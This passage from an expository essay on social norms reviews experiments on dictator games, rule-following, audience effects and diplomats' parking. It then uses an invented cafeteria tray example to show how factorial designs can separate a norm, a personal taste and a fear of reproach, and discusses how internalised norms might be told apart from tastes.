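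The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because they changed different things. Bicchieri and Xiao told dictators what other dictators thought. Raihani and McAuliffe's suggestion seemed to come from the experimenter, and they acknowledge that participants may have treated it as an instruction from an authority. Their study therefore shows that people respond to a request, which is different from responding to a group's expectations. They think it unlikely that participants disbelieved the statement about other dictators, since the website's users knew them as researchers who don't deceive participants, but they didn't ask participants whether they believed it.

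### When other people's behaviour is informative

People who learn what others do may also infer what is wise. A sign saying that 80% of diners return their trays might raise the return rate only by persuading newcomers that the staff don't clear tables, without changing the norm. The dictator game largely avoids this problem because dictators already know what each choice will earn them and the recipient. The cafeteria manager could reduce it by telling all diners how the tables get cleared, but giving only half of them the 80% figure.

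Gächter and colleagues ran a version of the traffic light task that comes closer to everyday life. 7,732 people did the task alone, then usually with up to six other people's circles moving on the screen, and then alone again. In the second round, 77% of participants without peers followed the rule, compared with 55% of those who saw six others jump the light. In groups of two or more peers, a single violator lowered the rate by about eight points, while seeing everyone wait made no significant difference.

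Many of these participants had already answered questions about the payoffs, so they did not need others to show them that jumping the light was profitable. In the third round, when participants were alone again, those who had seen only violators were still about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule than those who had seen none. A wish to fit in with those present cannot easily explain this difference. The participants may have learned that people don't take the rule seriously, or seeing violations may just have made them think about breaking it.

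In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) studied whether the effect of seeing someone break a rule depends on whether that person belongs to the participant's own group. They too found that seeing violations leads to more of them.

In a further test with 490 people, Gächter and colleagues found that seeing others break the rule also made breaking it seem less inappropriate. This is a problem for experiments meant to change only empirical expectations. If the visitor tells diners that few people return their trays, and fewer diners then return theirs, they may be responding to what others do or to what they now think others will tolerate. Measuring both expectations after the message would at least show whether it had changed both.

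### When choices can be hidden

A diner may care about expectations only because somebody could find out what the diner did. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, tested this by varying how much observers could learn from a dictator's gift.

They recruited 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and paired them to divide $20. Everyone in the room would see how much each dictator's partner received. But with a known probability, a computer decided instead of the dictator. For one set of pairs, the computer gave the partner $1 or $19, with equal chances. The others in the room could not tell whether the computer or the dictator had chosen. Each dictator chose a division for each of four probabilities. The table shows what dictators in these pairs chose at the lowest and highest probabilities.

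| Chance that the computer decides | Gave $10 | Gave $1 | Gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69% | 3% | 17% |
| 75% | 34% | 48% | 10% |

In the second row, a partner who receives $1 learns little about the dictator. The computer gives $1 in 37.5% of cases, and a dictator chooses to give it in 25% × 48%, or 12%. The partner can therefore work out that there is only about a one-in-four chance that the dictator chose to give the $1.

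A fixed taste for equal outcomes cannot explain why the number of dictators who split the money equally fell by half, because the dictators' options and the resulting earnings for both players stayed the same. Simple selfishness doesn't explain the choice of $1 either. A dictator who cared only about money would have given nothing, but these dictators gave up a dollar so that the computer could be blamed for the low gift. For a second set of pairs, the computer's low gift was nothing instead of $1. Among these pairs, the share of dictators who gave nothing grew with the chance that the computer would decide, and nobody gave $1.

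Andreoni and Bernheim explain this with a model in which people care about fairness to different degrees and also like others to think them fair. The model also explains why so many dictators give exactly half. Suppose a person's concern for fairness changes smoothly with the size of the gift. Near an equal split, giving a cent less makes almost no difference to fairness but leaves the person a cent richer, so they should always give slightly less than half. If others are watching, however, a gift of $9 marks the dictator as less fair than those who give $10, so some people who would privately prefer to give less give $10.

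Some of the remaining 34% may have shared equally because they cared a great deal about their reputation, rather than out of private conviction. The computer never gave $10, so a gift of that amount still proved that the dictator had chosen to be fair. To find out who would share without an audience, researchers would have to hide the fair choices as well as the selfish ones.

The experiment also does not show why dictators care about their reputation. They may dislike being thought unfair or fear consequences after the experiment, and Andreoni and Bernheim did not try to distinguish these. Hiding a choice may even change the norm. Krupka and Weber's raters judged a dictator who quietly left the game with $10 much less harshly than one who stayed and kept the money. If people see a $1 gift as more acceptable when a computer often makes it, some dictators may have been following a more lenient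 norm.

Experimenter demand arises here too, because dictators who made four similar decisions could see what the researchers were varying. Andreoni and Bernheim made sure that nobody, including themselves, could link a dictator to that dictator's full set of choices. They regard any remaining pressure from being watched as part of what they wanted to study.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

In the earlier example of pluralistic ignorance, fewer diners returned their trays once they learned that most of the others didn't mind trays being left. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott corrected the same kind of mistaken belief among young Saudi husbands in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), the study mentioned earlier.

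Researchers invited 500 married men in Riyadh, aged 18 to 35, to sessions of about 30 people from the same area. Each man said anonymously whether he thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, and guessed how many of the others in the room agreed. About 87% agreed, and roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated this support. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Each man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs.

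About 23% of the men who had not learned the true figure chose the job service, compared with 32% of those who had. When the researchers telephoned the men again three to five months later, about 16% of those who had learned the figure said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the others. The difference in how many wives had such jobs was small and could have been due to chance.

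The experiment shows that an observer would have been wrong to conclude, before the correction, that none of these men wanted their wives to work, because information about other men would not change the behaviour of someone who acted only on a personal preference. It also supports Kuran's point that a practice can depend on people not knowing what others privately think.

A man who learns that his neighbours support women's work may stop worrying about their disapproval, but he may also conclude that they know something he doesn't, for example that the jobs are safe or the pay is worthwhile. This is the ambiguity in Orzach's model. To separate the two effects, researchers could give all the men the same facts about jobs and pay before telling half of them about their neighbours' views.

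The men could also have signed up because they guessed that researchers who announced such high support wanted them to. Two findings make this less likely to be the whole explanation. The increase came mainly from men who had underestimated the support, whereas a wish to please the researchers should have affected the others too. The wives' job applications came months later, when no researcher was present, though the evidence for them is what the husbands reported by telephone.

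### People who move

People who move to another place leave behind their old group's punishments and most of its observers, but keep their tastes, habits and internalised norms. Studying people who move can therefore help show whether a practice depends on local conditions or on something people carry with them.

In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel studied parking violations by United Nations diplomats in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them park illegally and ignore the fines. Although they all faced the same streets and the same lack of enforcement, diplomats from countries that rank as highly corrupt in surveys accumulated significantly more unpaid tickets. Kuwait's mission had nearly 250 per diplomat per year, while Norway's and Sweden's had none.

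Differences in New York's law or its enforcement cannot explain this pattern, because every mission faced the same conditions. Enforcement still mattered, since unpaid violations fell by almost 98% when the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic licence plates in 2002. Data from only the later period would have shown little sign of the earlier differences between missions.

Fisman and Miguel attribute the differences to norms about corruption. Parking records alone don't establish that the diplomats had internalised these norms. A diplomat works among colleagues from home, who may notice the tickets and disapprove, and a government may punish staff who embarrass it abroad. The Norwegians may therefore have parked legally partly to avoid disapproval or punishment from home. The records would also look the same if diplomats from some countries minded a long walk from the car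 more than others did.

Diplomats are also not typical of their countries, because governments choose them. A corrupt government may give these posts to well-connected people with few scruples. A difference between two missions could then reflect how governments select diplomats, even if ordinary people in both countries had the same attitude to rules.

Selection can distort the conclusion in either direction. Suppose 80% of diners return their trays in the cafeteria of a company's main building and 35% do so in its branch office. Some accountants transfer from the main building to the branch, where they return 60% of their trays. In log-odds, the two buildings differ by 2.0 and the accountants are still 1.0 above their new colleagues, so they appear to have kept half of the difference.

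That calculation assumes that the accountants used to behave like everyone else in the main building. If the company tends to transfer untidy people, they may have returned only 60% of their trays before the move, in which case they have not changed. If it transfers tidy people who used to return 95%, their log-odds of returning a tray have fallen by about 2.5, which is more than the difference between the buildings. A record of the same accountants before and after the transfer would distinguish these cases. It would not show whether those who kept returning their trays had internalised a norm or liked clean tables, because either motive would persist after the move.

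## A design that separates norm, preference and belief

To measure a norm, a taste and a fear of reproach in the same people, an experiment has to change each of them separately. The following example is constructed and its numbers are invented. Let the log-odds that a diner returns the tray be

−e + o·k + g·s + d·p

where e is the effort of the walk, o is the diner's concern for the outcome (a clear table), g is the pull of the norm and d is the fear of a reproach. The other three letters are switches, each either 1 or 0:

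- k is 1 if the state of the table depends on the diner, and 0 if staff will remove any abandoned tray as soon as the diner has gone.
- s is 1 if the diner believes that others expect the tray back, and 0 if not. The visitor sets it with a card that gives the result of a genuine poll. Some cards describe a small group of regulars who mostly expect people to return their trays, and others describe a group who mostly don't mind.
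- p is 1 if people at other tables can see what the diner does, and 0 if the diner eats in a closed booth with its own exit.

Every card also gives the same figure for how many diners returned their trays last week, to hold empirical expectations constant. The visitor counts the trays in each condition without recording who left them.

Suppose e = 1, o = 0.5, g = 1.2 and d = 0.7. The visitor assigns diners at random to four conditions, turning off p, then s, then k.

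| Condition | k | s | p | Log-odds | Trays returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 80% |
| Nobody watches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 67% |
| Nobody watches or expects the return | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Staff also clear the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | 27% |

The visitor sees only the percentages, but can work upwards from the bottom row:

1. With everything off, only effort remains, so −e = ln(27/73) = −0.99, and e is about 1.
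2. At 38% the log-odds are −0.49. The rise of 0.5 is o.
3. At 67% they are 0.71. The rise of 1.2 is g.
4. At 80% they are 1.39. The rise of about 0.7 is d.

Each condition supplies one equation, so three conditions cannot fix four unknowns. If the visitor leaves out the condition where only the watching stops, she can work out from the other three that g and d add up to 1.9, but not the size of each. The results would fit either a norm of 1.9 with no fear or a fear of 1.9 with no norm. If the manager then put diners in booths and changed nothing else, 80% would return their trays if the 1.9 were all norm, and 38% if it were all fear.

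Four conditions are not always enough either. If staff did not clear the tables in any of them, k would always be 1, and the visitor would learn only that o − e = −0.5.

With 400 diners in each condition, the margins of error for o, g and d are about 0.3. That is enough to show that all three are above zero, but not to rank o and d.

### Causes that affect one another

The formula assumes that the causes add up. But diners may ignore a reproach unless they think others share the critic's view. If so, being watched adds 0.7 when s is 1 and nothing when s is 0. All four return rates stay the same, so the visitor would not notice the difference.

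The attribution would then depend on which switch is turned off first. Turning off p and then s attributes 0.7 to fear and 1.2 to the norm. Turning off s first lowers the log-odds from 1.4 to −0.5, which attributes the whole 1.9 to the norm. Both orders are valid, because the 0.7 requires both the norm and an audience. Gächter and colleagues also added motives one at a time in their traffic light task, so the effect they report for each motive depends on which others were already present.

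The remedy is to run all eight combinations of the switches. The table adds the four missing ones.

| k | s | p | If causes add up | If a reproach hurts only where a norm exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 43% | 27% |

Statisticians call this a factorial experiment. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates, who developed it for farming research. Fisher argued that experimenters usually don't know whether one factor acts independently of the others, and that conclusions apply more widely if they hold while other conditions vary.

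Yates defined a factor's main effect as its average effect over all settings of the other factors. Under the second explanation, being watched adds 0.7 in two of the four settings of k and s and nothing in the other two. Its main effect is therefore 0.35, which is not its actual effect in any setting. Yates therefore also calculated an interaction, which for two factors is half the difference between one factor's effect when the other is on and its effect when the other is off. Here the interaction between s and p is (0.7 − 0) / 2, or 0.35.

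Running eight conditions doesn't require more diners than running four. With 1,600 diners divided equally among the eight, the margin of error for each main effect is about 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the same number in four conditions. This is because every diner contributes to all three comparisons, whereas each comparison in the four-condition design uses only half the diners. Interactions are harder to measure. The margin of error for how much turning on s changes the effect of p is about 0.4, and halving it would take 6,400 diners.

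Medical researchers have disagreed about whether to worry about interactions. As Walwyn and colleagues recount, Richard Peto argued in 1978 that a factorial trial could answer two largely unrelated questions with the resources needed for one. A later trial gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks aspirin, the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, both or neither. The researchers assumed that neither drug affected the other's benefit, so they could use every patient to estimate the effect of each drug given alone. That assumption seems much less safe for trays, since reproaches are one of the ways people enforce norms.

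The visitor could get the greater precision with four conditions, one with all three switches on and one for each switch on its own. But this reduced design cannot separate main effects from interactions, a problem called aliasing, which *Design of experiments with multiple independent variables* (2009) lists as something to consider before leaving out combinations. If a reproach hurts only where a norm exists, the reduced design gives o as 0.85 instead of 0.5, so an interaction between the norm and the audience would look like a stronger taste for clean tables.

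Whether causes interact also depends on the scale. In the additive model, being watched always adds 0.7 to the log-odds, but it raises the return rate by 13 percentage points when the other two switches are on and by 16 when they are off. Differences between diners can also make an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose half the diners have log-odds 2 higher than the formula gives and the other half 2 lower. Starting from the third condition, turning on the norm raises each diner's log-odds by 1.2, but the overall return rate only rises from 45% to 58%, which looks like an effect of 0.5. To find the true figure, the visitor would have to observe the same diners in several conditions, and the diners might then guess what the experiment is about.

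*Causal inference from 2ᵏ factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) offers a framework that allows researchers to estimate quantities other than average effects. It does not start from a linear model, so the analysis avoids relying on a false formula. But to interpret a difference between conditions as the effect of a norm, the visitor still needs to know what the card changed in diners' minds.

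### Messages that move two switches

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, study what happens when a message changes more beliefs than the researcher intended. In their main example, researchers describe a country as "a democracy" or "not a democracy" to find out whether people are less willing to attack democracies. People who read "a democracy" are also more likely to think the country is in Europe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of democracy, even though researchers assign the descriptions at random.

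The requirement that a message leave background beliefs unchanged is closely related to an exclusion restriction. Dafoe and colleagues found signs that researchers were aware of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed. They suggest that people tend to update their beliefs about whatever usually accompanies the stated fact in real life. For instance, in cafeterias where the regulars don't mind abandoned trays, staff probably clear the tables. Suppose a diner who reads the permissive card therefore acts as if k had fallen from 1 to 0.6. The return rate in the third condition is then 33% instead of 38%, and the visitor calculates a norm of 1.4 and a taste of 0.3, wrongly attributing 0.2 of the taste to the norm.

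The permissive card might also persuade diners that nobody will scold them. The four-condition design gives some protection against this, because the visitor uses the card only after diners are in closed booths. The eight-condition design loses this protection, because in some conditions diners read the card in view of others. If the card halves the chance of a reproach that diners expect, the return rate with k and p on and s off is 46%, between the two predictions in the table. The visitor might then report that the norm makes reproaches more painful, when it has only made them seem more likely.

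Dafoe and colleagues recommend detecting such leaks with placebo tests, which check beliefs that the message should not affect. The visitor could ask how long an abandoned tray would stay on the table. If the answers differ between the two cards, the cards have changed k as well as s.

They also compared three ways of preventing leaks. Asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract did not help. Stating background facts fixed beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but not about others. Describing a situation in which chance determined the feature of interest was the most widely effective method. In the cafeteria, the visitor could announce that a random draw decides which of two groups of regulars uses the room each day. Diners would then have less reason to infer anything about the staff from the attitudes of that day's group, though a public draw might make them suspect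 an experiment about trays.

The visitor must also measure the belief that the card was supposed to change, as *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* recommends. Without this measurement, even a clean message shows only the direction of the effect, not its size. Suppose diners who read the strict card think 90% of the regulars expect trays back, and those who read the permissive card think 30% do. The card has then moved s by 0.6. If the effect is proportional to the belief, a change of 1.2 in the log-odds implies a full effect of 1.2 / 0.6, or 2.0.

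Asking diners about their expectations before they decide may draw their attention to the trays, and asking afterwards may lead them to make excuses. The visitor could instead ask other diners, chosen at random, who read the same cards but don't have to decide.

### Norms that no switch turns off

Even perfect switches would not reveal an internalised norm. Suppose the walk is more tiring than the visitor thinks, with e = 2.2, but diners have internalised the rule, which adds m = 1.2 to the log-odds in every condition. With everything off, the log-odds are still 1.2 − 2.2 = −1. Because m and e appear only as m − e, all eight return rates match those of diners who have no internalised norm and find the walk easier. The visitor therefore mistakes the norm for a milder dislike of walking. If the rule is "don't leave a mess for others", it has no force when staff clear the table, so the visitor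 instead records it as part of o.

Halving the walk would help distinguish diners with the internalised norm from the others. If effort is proportional to distance, the return rate with everything off would rise from 27% to 52% for diners with the norm, but only to 38% for the others. A rise to 52% would show that diners value returning the tray for its own sake, but not whether they feel obliged to or just enjoy leaving things in order.

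The gap may be large. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* compared the weights of several motives across four experiments. People's own views of what one should do ranked first or second in each, ahead of material payoffs. Such views aren't necessarily internalised norms, but they don't disappear when a card changes what others expect.

On Bicchieri's account, g correctly leaves out diners with an internalised norm, because they are not following a social norm. This leaves open whether the visitor loses anything by classifying those diners' motive as taste.

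One answer is that an internalised norm works like any other goal. A definition by Conte and colleagues, quoted in *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, describes internalisation as a mental process that takes in norms and produces new goals. Once a diner has the goal of returning the tray, its origin has no further effect on whether the tray goes back. There is a strong case that people have a psychological system dedicated to norms, but the philosopher Daniel Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, thinks nobody has yet made a convincing case that this system has its own kind of motivation. If it doesn't, an internalised norm may just be a preference that began as a norm.

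The opposing answer is that the experiment looked at too little behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* points out that people who adopt a norm often want others to follow it too. *How we learn social norms* adds that people who have internalised a norm react emotionally when others break it. The visitor could show diners a film of someone leaving a tray in a cafeteria that the diners will never enter. Someone who only likes eating at a clean table has no reason to mind, while someone who thinks that people should return their trays may be indignant. But the visitor could redescribe that indignation as a taste for living in a world where people return their trays, as with Sen's slices of cake.

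Internalised norms might also make people less responsive to costs and benefits. *The Rationale for Consuming Cognitive Enhancement Drugs in University Students and Teachers* found that a drug's usefulness made people more willing to take it if they had only weakly internalised a norm against doing so, but made virtually no difference if they had strongly internalised the norm. This is what we would expect from a rule that excludes an option before any weighing begins, but a strong distaste could produce a similar pattern. In the logit model, someone with log-odds of −5 takes the drug 0.7% of the time, and a benefit that adds 1 to the log-odds raises that to only 1.8%. The same benefit takes an undecided person from 50% to 73%.

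Questionnaires don't settle the matter. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, Deutchman and Yang (2026) treat internalisation as a matter of degree and look for three signs of it: people want to do the act for its own sake, consider it important and care little about how it affects their reputation. They asked 535 people to rate various behaviours. Among things people should do, those related to harm scored 9.5 points higher on a 100-point scale of intrinsic motivation than conventional ones such as good manners. Among things people should avoid, the two kinds did not differ significantly. Deutchman and Yang conclude that for many behaviours there is no clear boundary between social and moral norms. Their signs are even less suited to separating norms from tastes, because a diner who loves clean tables would also return the tray for its own sake and care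 little about reputation.

The right answer depends on what the visitor wants to predict. The two descriptions give the same return rate for any setting of the three switches, so a manager who only wants to predict that rate does not need to distinguish them. The distinction matters if the manager wants to know what diners will do in twenty years, because a norm that people absorbed from their group may fade if the group abandons it.

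### What the longer run could add

Suppose that the group permanently stops expecting diners to return their trays, and that each year diners lose a tenth of their remaining internalised norm. After ten years, m has fallen from 1.2 to 0.42, and the return rate with every switch off has fallen from 27% to 14%. If the diners' motive had been an independent taste, the rate would have stayed at 27%. A lasting change in s can therefore distinguish an internalised norm from an independent taste, which a card read over one lunch cannot do, provided that nothing else about the diners' tastes changes in those ten years.

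Short experiments seem unable to produce such a change. In *Distinguishing fast change in social norms and slow change in personal norms* (Batzke and Ernst, 2024), 365 people in Germany played 17 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with two computer-controlled partners they believed were real people. The partners mostly cooperated with one group and mostly defected with the other, but both groups experienced phases of each. Participants' beliefs about what others did and approved of changed quickly with each phase. Their views of what they themselves should do changed less, and by the end the two groups' averages, 46 and 44 on a scale of about 100, did not differ significantly.

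Yet these personal views were the only kind of norm that independently predicted how much participants planned to cooperate afterwards. This was a correlation, and people who intended to defect may have adjusted their principles to match. Still, the influence that is easiest to change in an experiment may not be the one that affects behaviour most.

Field experiments can last longer. *Promoting iron folic acid consumption using social norms* describes a randomised trial that tried to change norms about taking a dietary supplement and followed people for 18 months to test whether earlier changes in norms led to later changes in behaviour. The visitor could run a campaign about returning trays in randomly chosen cafeterias and end it after a year or two. Once diners there no longer believed that others expected them to return their trays, the visitor would check whether they still returned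 more than diners in other cafeterias. If so, they might have internalised the norm or just formed a habit.

Upbringing provides variation over a still longer period. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* describes internalisation as starting in early childhood and being very hard to reverse. Comparing adults whose parents did and didn't teach them to return trays would be misleading, because tidy parents may pass on a taste for tidiness as well as a rule. A better comparison would use a school that began to require pupils to return their trays in a certain year, so that children who left just before never learned the rule there. If the younger pupils, as adults, return more trays with every switch off, their schooling is the likely cause.

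Even this would identify where the motive came from but not what it is now. The school may have taught the children that people should return their trays, or given them a liking for clean tables that no longer feels like a duty. Practice may also have made the walk seem less of a nuisance. Any motive that began with the school's rule could count as an internalised norm if such norms are defined by their history, but if they are defined by a present sense of obligation, researchers would still have to find out what these adults think of people who leave their trays.
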